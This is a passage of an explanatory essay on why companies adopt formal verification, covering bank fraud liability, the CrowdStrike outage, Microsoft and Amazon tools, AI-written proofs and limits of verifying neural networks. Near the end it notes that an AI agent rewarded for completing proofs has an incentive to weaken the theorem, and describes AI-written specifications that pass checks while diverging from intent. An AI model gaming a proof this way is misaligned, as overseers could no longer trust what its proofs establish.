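Two comparisons come close to testing the rule, because one term changed much more than the others in each. The first concerns loss share. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson compared countries with different rules for disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed.

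American banks spent less on security, but more effectively, and suffered much less fraud. Bearing a larger share of the loss therefore seems to improve the choice of protection as well as the budget, and the rule has no term for the better choice. None of these banks was buying proofs, so the comparison supports only the reasoning about s.

Smart cards are a comparison for g. Lecomte and colleagues observed that demand for proof fell when the Common Criteria began requiring formal methods only at a higher assurance level. A flaw in a card still cost at least as much as before.

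A buyer who pays mainly for g wants the certificate and may not care whether the evidence lowers the risk. Anderson points out that the vendor pays the laboratory for a Common Criteria evaluation. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the party that would rely on the product evaluated it. Moore and Anderson (2011) write in *Economics and Internet Security* that vendors have repeatedly gamed such certification schemes.

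Market access is also worth little if customers cannot recognise good evidence. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who offers the average, $2,000, gets only bad cars, because no owner of a good one will sell at that price. The price therefore falls towards $1,000. Moore and Anderson think many security products sell in markets like this, where vendors do better to spend on marketing than on engineering. Depositors who see only that a contract is "verified" likewise cannot tell good evidence from bad.

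### A gain that nobody buys

Society gains from a tool whenever (p0 − p1) × L exceeds C. Each buyer counts only its own share of the loss, so a tool can be worth its cost to society and still find no buyer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 projects use the same free compiler and each holds $10 million. The chance that a compiler flaw empties all 50 projects is 4%, and a $5 million proof about the compiler would lower it to 1%.

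- The 50 projects together would save 3% of $500 million, or $15 million, which is three times the cost.
- Any one project would save 3% of $10 million, or $300,000.
- The compiler's developers hold no deposits and would save nothing.

If the projects split the bill, each would pay $100,000 and gain $300,000. But a project that doesn't pay gets the proven compiler anyway, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Vyper's users were in roughly this position before the theft from Curve.

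Economists call protection a public good when it covers people whether or not they paid for it. Moore and Anderson describe how Hal Varian applied Jack Hirshleifer's distinction between kinds of public goods to computer security. On an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood wall, everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. A city defending itself against missiles depends on its best shot. Varian added the case in which safety depends on everyone's combined effort, as when many people test the same software.

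A proof about a shared compiler resembles the best shot, because one good proof protects everybody and a second adds little. Such a proof needs a funder that has a large enough stake or can collect money from the others. Foundations filled this role for Ethereum, and governments can too. Huisman and colleagues list the control system of the Maeslant storm surge barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area, among the successes of formal methods.

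Lawmakers can also move the loss to a party that can prevent it. Varian observed that computer owners might pay $100 to protect their own machines but not $1 to keep them from taking part in an attack on Amazon. He proposed that network operators bear the cost of attacks coming from their networks, because they could then press their users to install protection.

### What a thief adds

Of the three cases, only smart contracts had to withstand thieves. If each use has probability q of hitting a fault by chance, then n uses hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The withdrawal function has 51 bad amounts among 10^77, so a billion random requests a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have missed them all. An attacker who reads the code can work out a bad amount in minutes and then needs only one request to trigger the fault.

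A fault's rarity therefore gives no protection once somebody is looking for it. The search is worthwhile if finding the fault costs less than the prize, so a larger L also raises p0. If the deposits in a contract double, the expected loss more than doubles, because more people have a reason to search.

Anderson put numbers on the attacker's advantage. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of them, so the chance that the defender has also found the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times what his assumptions give.)

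He saw two main ways to solve this problem. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or engineers might make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it. Proof can do both, which is why it is worth more against theft than against accidents. But it covers only the properties somebody has written down, and Balancer's depositors lost money to a bug outside those properties.

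Intel faced no thieves, but the rarity of the Pentium's error gave it little protection either. The relevant probability, p0, was the chance that at least one of millions of users would notice the error, which was far higher than the chance that it would harm a given user.

A company may also have good reason to wait for the first loss. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Moore in which a defender does not know which part of a system attackers will find easiest to break. Suppose a system has one serious fault, which could be in any of ten parts, and a proof about each part costs $1 million. Proving everything in advance costs $10 million. Waiting costs the loss plus $1 million for the part that failed, so it is cheaper if the loss is $5 million but not if it is $50 million.

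This may be partly why purchases so often follow a loss. After a failure, the company knows where to look. Intel's new research group, for example, began with the arithmetic unit. Waiting for a failure makes sense only if the company can survive the first loss.

### Who paid for the inventions

The losses paid for companies to adopt tools that already existed. Researchers had developed most of them long before, largely with public money.

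| Tool | Origin | Industrial use |
|---|---|---|
| LCF and its descendants HOL and HOL Light, theorem provers | Robin Milner at Stanford, 1972, with money from the US defence research agency; Mike Gordon at Cambridge in the 1980s | Intel's Itanium, around 2000 |
| The Boyer-Moore prover and its successor ACL2 | Robert Boyer and J Moore at Edinburgh from 1971, later in the United States with Navy and other federal money | AMD's K5, 1995 |
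| Abstract interpretation | Patrick and Radhia Cousot at Grenoble, 1977 | The Ariane 5 rocket, after an overflow destroyed the first one in 1996; Airbus from the early 2000s |
| Event-B, an extension of the B method to whole systems | Four European research projects, according to Lecomte and colleagues | New York subway line 7, 2012 |
| CompCert | Xavier Leroy at Inria, the French public institute for computing research, in the 2000s | ATR's turboprops, 2026 |

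Defence agencies were customers as well as sponsors. The US Department of Defense's 1983 Orange Book required a formal specification and proofs about the design for its highest class. Few products reached that class. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system for it but cancelled the product in 1990, just before it went on sale, partly because the company expected too few customers. Government demand without a private loss to motivate it had produced tools and trained people, but not much of a market.

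The operating system core seL4 has a similar history. NICTA, a research centre funded mainly by Australian governments, completed the main proof in 2009. From 2012 the US defence research agency, by then called DARPA, paid for a programme that put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired attackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to make proof usable by non-specialist engineers.

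In the rule, C therefore covers only the cost of adoption. In 1995, Intel did not have to pay for two decades of work on theorem provers, and could not have bought that work quickly at any price. Research on tools is a public good, since any company can use the published results. The solver Z3 is an exception, because Microsoft developed it with its own money, and several makers of tools for smart contracts now depend on it.

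### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and closing businesses. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, which insures against such interruptions, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion directly. That included $1.9 billion in health care and about $860 million at six airlines. The estimated total was more than ten times Intel's charge for the flawed Pentium.

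CrowdStrike's program runs in the core of Windows and compares activity on the computer with patterns that arrive in frequent update files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of one kind of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st field and the program never tried to read that input. The new file required a comparison with the 21st input, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value in the 21st field.

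The conditions for proof seemed to be in place. The requirement, "never read past the end of a list", fits on one line, and sound analysers of the kind Airbus uses check for this error. Such a tool would have had to assume that an update file could refer to any field, so it would have warned about the read.

CrowdStrike chose other measures. Within six days its engineers had added a runtime check that prevents reads past the end of the input array. They also made the company's build tool compare the number of inputs each pattern type expects with the number the program supplies, added tests for every field, and began sending updates to a few computers first. Two outside firms started to review the code. The build tool's comparison establishes one small property for every pattern type, but nobody announced a proof about the whole program.

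CrowdStrike's small share of the loss helps to explain this. After insurance, it reported outage expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, which together are about 3% of the $5.4 billion. This share is rough, because the expenses leave out the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep customers, and the $5.4 billion leaves out every smaller company. Even if CrowdStrike's true cost was three times as high, it bore less than a tenth of the loss.

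With $178 million at stake, a proof effort that cost $10 million (an invented figure) would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of such an outage by more than 5.6 percentage points. If CrowdStrike had borne the whole $5.4 billion loss, a reduction of 0.2 points would have been enough. The cheap check on the length of the list had already removed most of the danger from this error, so a proof would have prevented even less loss.

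Customers did not leave in large numbers. Revenue rose from $3.95 billion to $4.81 billion in the fiscal year after the outage, and CrowdStrike (2026) called the quarter that ended in July 2026 the best in its history. But its shares fell by about a third in the weeks after the outage before recovering, so managers may have feared a larger loss than the company eventually bore.

The courts have so far shifted little of the loss to CrowdStrike. Judges dismissed a suit by shareholders and one by airline passengers, who have appealed. Delta Air Lines, which puts its losses at about $500 million, is still suing. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied in 2024 that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Parametrix expected insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the losses. Some customers may have recovered more in other ways. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses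 Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's argument that third parties had already compensated United Airlines in full.

### Memory errors and software licences

Reading or writing outside the memory a program has reserved is one of the oldest errors in software. The Morris worm used such an error to spread across the early internet in 1988. In 2019 Microsoft said about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were errors of this kind. The losses have been enormous, and the requirement to stay within reserved memory hardly varies from one program to the next, yet few companies have paid for proofs that their software meets it.

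Software licences usually disclaim liability or limit it to the price of the product, which pushes s towards zero. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) names diffuse liability for attacks as one reason the internet is insecure. Moore and Anderson add that a company trying to make its platform dominant neglects security at first, because strict security rules make work harder for the software developers it has to attract, and adds security once it has won the market.

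The cost of proof matters too. An analyser tailored to flight software raises few false alarms there, but on a web browser it might raise more than anyone could check. Changing the programming language was cheaper. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely, so the programmer gets a narrow proof with every build. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its engineers wrote more new code in such languages. Proof of this kind spread when its cost, C, fell, without any change in who bears the loss.

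### Microsoft and Amazon

Some companies adopted formal methods without a famous disaster. Microsoft's problem was drivers, the programs Windows uses to operate printers, network cards and other devices. Hardware makers write most drivers, but a faulty one can crash the whole computer, and users tended to blame Windows. Other companies' mistakes therefore caused Microsoft a steady flow of small losses.

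Around 2000 its researchers began a project called SLAM, which became the Static Driver Verifier. Microsoft gave the tool to driver developers free of charge. One of its rules concerns locks: a driver must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. A driver might contain this code:

1. Acquire the lock.
2. Copy the packet counter into a variable called "old".
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock, handle the request and add 1 to the counter.
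4. If the counter differs from "old", go back to step 1.
5. Release the lock.

SLAM at first ignores all the data and assumes that every test can go either way. It finds an apparent error in which no request is waiting, step 4 goes back to step 1, and the driver acquires a lock it already holds. SLAM then compares this path with the real code and finds it impossible, because with no request waiting, the counter still equals "old" and step 4 cannot go back. It adds one fact to its description, whether the counter equals "old", and searches again. Now the driver always releases the lock before returning to step 1 and always holds it on reaching step 5, so it passes.

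Microsoft had to write the rules for its driver-checking tool only once for thousands of drivers, so the cost per driver was small. As with Intel's arithmetic, nobody had to work out separately what each program should do. The tool checks only how drivers use Windows. CrowdStrike's program runs as a driver and had passed Microsoft's certification tests, but the faulty file reached it later, as data.

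Amazon's cloud division began using the modelling language TLA+ in 2011, according to Huisman and colleagues, to meet its contractual obligations and check aggressively optimised designs. Amazon runs the services itself, so it answers to its customers if it loses their data. Its engineers model a design in at most a few hundred lines and leave the code to ordinary testing. In the database DynamoDB, the model checker found a 35-step sequence that could lose data and that no reviewer had noticed. Amazon reported that engineers learned the language well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks, so C was low.

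Amazon also found that formal methods shortened time to market, so g should include any benefit that does not depend on a failure, such as the faster code that CompCert gave Airbus. Lecomte and colleagues list three reasons for adoption (a standard, a customer's demand or a tenfold gain in speed), which all belong under g or C. None is a possible loss, although a customer such as the Paris metro may insist on proof because it fears one.

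### The companies that never appear in the histories

Histories of formal verification mostly tell of companies that adopted it. Sorting the examples by whether a large loss came first gives a different picture:

| | Turned to proof | Did not turn to proof |
|---|---|---|
| After a large loss of its own | Intel, Curve | CrowdStrike, most companies hit through memory errors |
| Without such a loss | Airbus, AMD, the Paris metro, Microsoft, Amazon | Most of the software industry |

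Some companies adopted formal proof without a famous loss, and others had one and did not adopt it. The examples are too few and too hand-picked to show how often a loss leads to proof, and nobody has counted the companies in the right-hand column. If only 2 in 100 companies turned to proof after a disaster, a history of those two would still make the link look strong.

The software in that column is often good enough without proof. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, recall that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, asked how software had become so reliable without proof. The answers included better programming languages, inspection and testing. They also cite a finding that inspection, automatic code analysis and systematic testing can together remove up to 99% of defects. Where that is true, p0 is already low and a proof would save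 little.

Successful adoption can also depend on luck. Huisman and colleagues note that many of the well-known successes needed an individual academic who pushed hard, built a relationship with a company and adapted the tools to its software. A company that faced the same possible loss but had no such person might never appear in the literature.

Evidence about p1 is also weak. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers. They intended to use formal methods more than they had before, but found them hard to use and named scalability, skills and education among the main obstacles. The paper's review of earlier work found little strong evidence of effectiveness. The existing evidence was mostly anecdotal and rarely based on comparisons.

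Because so many of its terms are unmeasured, the rule can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. A counterexample would be a company that faced a large and likely loss of its own, had an exact requirement and an affordable tool, and still declined to use it. Balancer may come close, since the fuzzing its auditors recommended would have cost very little compared with the later theft. But most of the stolen money belonged to depositors, and nobody knows how likely Balancer's developers thought a theft was when they decided how much checking was enough.

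## Proofs written by AI and proofs about AI

The cost of writing proofs fell sharply in 2025 and 2026 because AI systems began to do most of the writing. This helps the owners of ordinary software wherever they can state exactly what it must do. Proofs about AI systems themselves are harder, because so far engineers can state exact requirements only for small networks with narrow jobs.

### From failed compilation to Fermat's Last Theorem

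In early 2025 AI systems were still poor at this work. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) describes VeriBench, a set of 113 tasks in which a model is given a short Python program or its description and must write a Lean version, tests, theorems that express correctness, and the proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, wrote Lean code that compiled in only 12.5% of the tasks.

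In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together on such a proof since 2024.

Proofs about software now take less human effort too. CertiRocq is a compiler for the language of the theorem prover Rocq. One of its steps names every intermediate result, turning f(g(x)) into "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Experts had spent several months proving that a closely related step never changes what a program computes. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 used their proof as a template for a proof about this step. She guided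 the model but wrote none of the proof code. Comparing this work with the experts' months is a little unfair, since they had to invent the method.

The blockchain company Category Labs reports in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that its engineers spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction the network accepts can still pay its fee when it runs. They now expect that AI agents could write over 95% of such a proof, reducing the work to less than one person-week.

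### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest demonstration came in October 2026 from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup. They avoided the slow job of writing specifications by starting from existing tests.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on widely used open-source libraries. For each library, developers have written small programs called entry points, which pass a string of bytes to the library's functions. The fuzzer generates the strings and reports any that crash the entry point. Each entry point therefore comes with a requirement, "this input does not cause a crash", which the fuzzer checks one input at a time. The researchers changed "this input" to "every input under 64 MB". Fuzzing could never check them all, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

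The work on each entry point went roughly as follows:

1. A compiler turns the entry point, the library and the supporting C code into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. The theorem states that, for every allowed input, this program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
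4. If the program has a bug, the theorem is false. Claude repairs the code and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

A small example shows what Claude has to find. Suppose a library copies a name from the input into an 8-byte buffer and stops only at the first zero byte. A 9-byte name then makes the program write outside the buffer. The repaired loop also stops after 8 bytes or at the end of the input.

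The proof then needs the invariant that i is at most 8 and at most the length of the input. The invariant holds at the start, when i is 0. The loop continues only while i is below both limits, so each read and write is in bounds, and adding 1 to i leaves it at or below both limits. Real libraries have thousands of loops, and finding the invariants used to take experts most of their time.

Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 750,000 per entry point, and nobody has to read them. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines, which may include discarded attempts.

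According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries had already been fuzzed, so this is good evidence that proof catches errors that heavy testing misses. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

### What the 239 proofs leave out

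The theorem covers only crashes, so an image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy it. So would a library with a fault in a function that no entry point calls. The programs run on a single thread, so the theorem doesn't cover timing errors such as Alice's two overlapping transfers. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux, which people have to trust matches the real one.

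The choice of processor matters most in practice. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people also use glibc, a more complicated C library than the one in the proofs. Leip works for the security firm Zellic, which in September 2026 began a similar project for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers.

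Leip illustrates the difference with a function that compares two pieces of text. The simple version on RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. On the x86 processor that Zellic studied, glibc uses an optimised version with 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. Before the program's own code starts, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library on RISC-V. By the end of October, Zellic had proved a security property for complete runs of one small program, under assumptions that included a specific processor model. AI labour may overcome the greater complexity of x86 programs, but every new platform also needs its own trusted model.

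Google DeepMind took on a harder kind of requirement with the encrypted messaging service Signal. Its AlphaProof Code system proved properties of Signal's main library, as compiled for ARM processors, the type in most phones. One property is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft.

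No fuzz test expresses these properties, so people guided an AI agent in writing them down. *AlphaProof Code*, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor. (*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million" lines of proof.) People must still read and trust the 26,000 lines, which are three times as long as the C code of seL4, because a mistake in them could make the proofs worthless.

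### Investors before customers

On 29 October 2026, &Truth announced a $70 million seed round to build tools that check code and produce proofs others can inspect. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names the company's founders as Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, and Chris Hsu, who used to run the investment firm Kilometre Capital. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, has joined as "Chief Lean Officer" (Ullrich, 2026).

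&Truth says that AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and that its own methods add another factor of 100. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that the company's announcement included no benchmark results for either figure. The announcement described the investors as leaders in AI safety and venture capital but did not name them.

Other companies have a narrower focus. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from the startup Harmonic repaired bugs in a C library for very large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same results as the original. SF-Tensor is formally defining the low-level language of Nvidia's chips so that it can prove that programs running on them are correct.

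All this money comes from investors, who are betting that customers will follow. Few customers have identified themselves publicly. Dina reports that one of them, the exchange Curve, pays Sequent, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Keles lists several people who have publicly praised formal verification, including the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and the head of the web company Vercel. Most of them build software tools and might use proofs on their own code. Anthropic and Google themselves paid for the proofs about other people's libraries, and the demonstration was probably worth more to them than the protection.

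There is still good reason to expect demand for proofs, because flaws have become cheaper to find as proofs have become cheaper to produce. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of only 629 repairs, about one in eight. A project that receives such reports every week has to fix the flaws one at a time, while a proof rules out a whole class of them. In the buyer's rule, p0 has gone up and C has come down.

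CrowdStrike's outage shows how much the price of a proof matters. At an assumed $10 million, a proof had to lower the chance of such an outage by 5.6 percentage points to pay for itself. At a hundredth of that price, a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough. This estimate covers only the price of proving, and somebody at CrowdStrike would still have had to decide what to prove.

### The requirement becomes the expensive part

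Runtime Verification, the company behind the KEVM tool for smart contracts, made this point in September 2026, three weeks before the results from Anthropic and Theorem. It was responding to a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a piece of Anthropic's software in formal terms and got 16 sets of corrections from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But they argue that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct, because the AI had written the model, the specification and the proof, and perhaps nobody had reviewed the model or the specification.

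A formal model written by AI may not match the code it describes. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep its copies on several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI systems, the TLA+ models scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

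The specification may also differ from what its author intended. A researcher gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool translated the claim into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim can be proved even though the original is false. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

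Tolmach and Klaus sell expert verification, so they stand to gain from this conclusion, but the figures come from other groups' benchmarks. Their main remedy is to derive the model from the code by fixed rules. Anthropic, Zellic and Google go further and prove theorems about the compiled program, which leaves only the processor and the operating system to model.

The easiest way to get a specification is to use one that already exists. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests, and Harmonic used the slow version of a program as the specification for the fast one. For translations from Rocq to Lean, Theorem's *lf-lean* uses a tool that reads the Rocq program and generates the theorem that any correct Lean version must satisfy. Equivalence checking of chips spread because it, too, could use an existing specification.

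Keles doubts that this approach applies very widely. He compares software to a car. A database has a clear job, as an engine does, but there is no formula for a good user interface or a comfortable seat. He also thinks that making proofs easier to produce has weakened an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, its authors' reputations depended on choosing a meaningful theorem, and other researchers built on it and found its flaws. With perhaps a thousand times as much "formally verified" software, buyers cannot rely on those checks. Keles wants people to say which properties of which system they have proved, which would have helped Balancer's depositors.

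Adoption can fail even when the proof is good. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers: missing tools, cost, and owners who do not switch to the verified code. It predicts that AI will help with many of them but is unlikely to overcome organisational inertia soon.

### A proof about two neurons

A neural network is also a program, and its code is short even when the network is large. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with 0. The difficulty is that training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, and nobody has documented what each one is for.

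Researchers first needed a requirement they could state without defining a cat or a stop sign. The usual choice is local robustness, which requires that if the network handles an input x correctly, it makes the same decision for every input x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most ε. Interest in this property grew after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer.

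Suppose a vehicle drives on if a network's output y is above 0 and brakes otherwise. The network has two inputs and two neurons:

- h1 is x1 + x2, or 0 if that is negative.
- h2 is x1 − x2, or 0 if that is negative.
- The output is y = h1 − h2.

For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the neurons give 3 and 1, so y is 2 and the vehicle drives on. To find out whether small changes could alter this, a verifier replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

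| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x2 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h1 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.2 |
| y | 1 to 3 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

For ε = 0.25, y is always at least 1, which completes the proof. For ε = 0.6, the result is inconclusive. The value −0.4 comes from subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1, but h2 is largest when x1 is 2.6 and h1 is smallest when x1 is 1.4. Since x1 cannot have both values at once, this is the same kind of false alarm that a range analysis raised on the bank's repaired withdrawal function.

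The verifier can settle the question by splitting it into two cases. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.8. If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 1.8. The decision is therefore safe for ε = 0.6 as well. It is not safe for ε = 1.2, because x1 = 2 and x2 = −0.2 give y = 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which makes the vehicle brake.

Every neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300, or about 10^90. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs and splitting into cases only where they must. The verifier α,β-CROWN has repeatedly won the field's annual competition and can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but large language models have hundreds of billions or more.

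The guarantee also reduces accuracy. Researchers have trained networks specifically to make such proofs possible on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In work up to 2024, when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, the best of these networks classified only about half of the unaltered photographs correctly, and proofs succeeded for about a third. Ordinary networks get more than 95% right. A company that bought this kind of assurance would have to sell a much less accurate product. Each proof also covers only one photograph and its close neighbours, so it guarantees nothing about the next picture a camera takes.

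### Collision avoidance and the aviation rules

The best-known success of neural-network verification is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which has much better requirements than "recognise a stop sign". Its logic was a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

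Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test a solver called Reluplex. Barrett later co-founded &Truth. Because the networks have so few inputs, each with a physical meaning, the researchers could write requirements that cover whole regions of the sky. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved most of the requirements they tried and found a counterexample to one, in which a network gave an instruction it should not have. Some of the checks took hours or days.

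A network can give acceptable advice at each moment and still steer an aircraft into danger over a minute. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the compressed networks together with a model of how the aircraft move, and found cases that ended in a near collision. The earlier proofs were valid, but no requirement had covered the whole flight.

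A manufacturer could not install such a network simply by following DO-178, because engineers cannot trace individual weights to written requirements. Regulators are therefore writing separate rules. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny to the data. A manufacturer must define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. EASA and Collins Aerospace have also studied how formal methods could supply part of the evidence, using a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last.

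In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates components that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. Committees of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a common standard since 2019. At the start of 2026 these were still proposals and drafts, and manufacturers had no equivalent of DO-333 to tell them which tests a proof about a network may replace.

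### Why "is honest" is not a specification

The method that worked for ACAS Xu does not transfer to language models, partly because they are too large and partly because local robustness makes little sense for text. Adding the single word "not" to "the patient is allergic to penicillin" should completely change a model's answer, whereas a paraphrase that changes every word should leave it the same.

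The behaviour people care about is even harder to specify. Suppose an engineer tries to specify honesty as "every sentence the model asserts is true". The verifier would need a formal account of which sentences are true. A model that never asserts anything would pass, like the bank function that rejects every request, and so would one that misleads people with carefully selected facts. The engineer could instead require that the model assert only what it believes, but this would need a definition of belief in terms of weights and activations, and interpretability researchers have not agreed on one.

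Whether a model's output does harm depends on facts outside the model. "Take one gram of paracetamol" is ordinary advice for an adult but dangerous for a small child, so the text alone can't determine whether it is harmful. A specification of "does no harm" would have to include who is reading, what they will do and what counts as harm.

Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around a model, as SF-Tensor does. A proof that a chip multiplies matrices correctly would show that the chip runs the network as designed, but not that the network's answers are honest.

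### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to the effects of an AI system on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Barrett. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
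- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI system's actions meet the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that they do not.

A proof can be about an AI system's output rather than its network's weights. Suppose an AI system schedules power stations, and the specification requires the frequency of the British grid to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The AI proposes a schedule along with a proof that the schedule keeps the modelled grid within those limits. A small checker examines the proof, so nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its proposal. If the proof fails, a conventional controller takes over.

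In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple. It set out to fund mathematical languages and tools for world models, as well as AI to help write the models and proofs. It also planned to fund trials in areas such as energy.

Andrew Dickson gave the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. Physicists can model a bridge well, but nobody has a model of the human body, let alone a society, that is accurate enough to prove that an action will hurt no one. Even with a perfect model, engineers could not measure the starting conditions they would need. Dickson does not expect advances in AI to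 remove these obstacles soon.

David Manheim replied the same year with the example of self-driving cars, for which Mobileye engineers had already worked out safe-distance rules. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the one behind takes a second to react. The front car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car can brake at 5 or more. In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 metres before it brakes and 40 while it brakes, and the front car covers 25, so a gap of 35 metres is enough. The engineers needed only limits on what the other car could do, not a model of its driver's mind.

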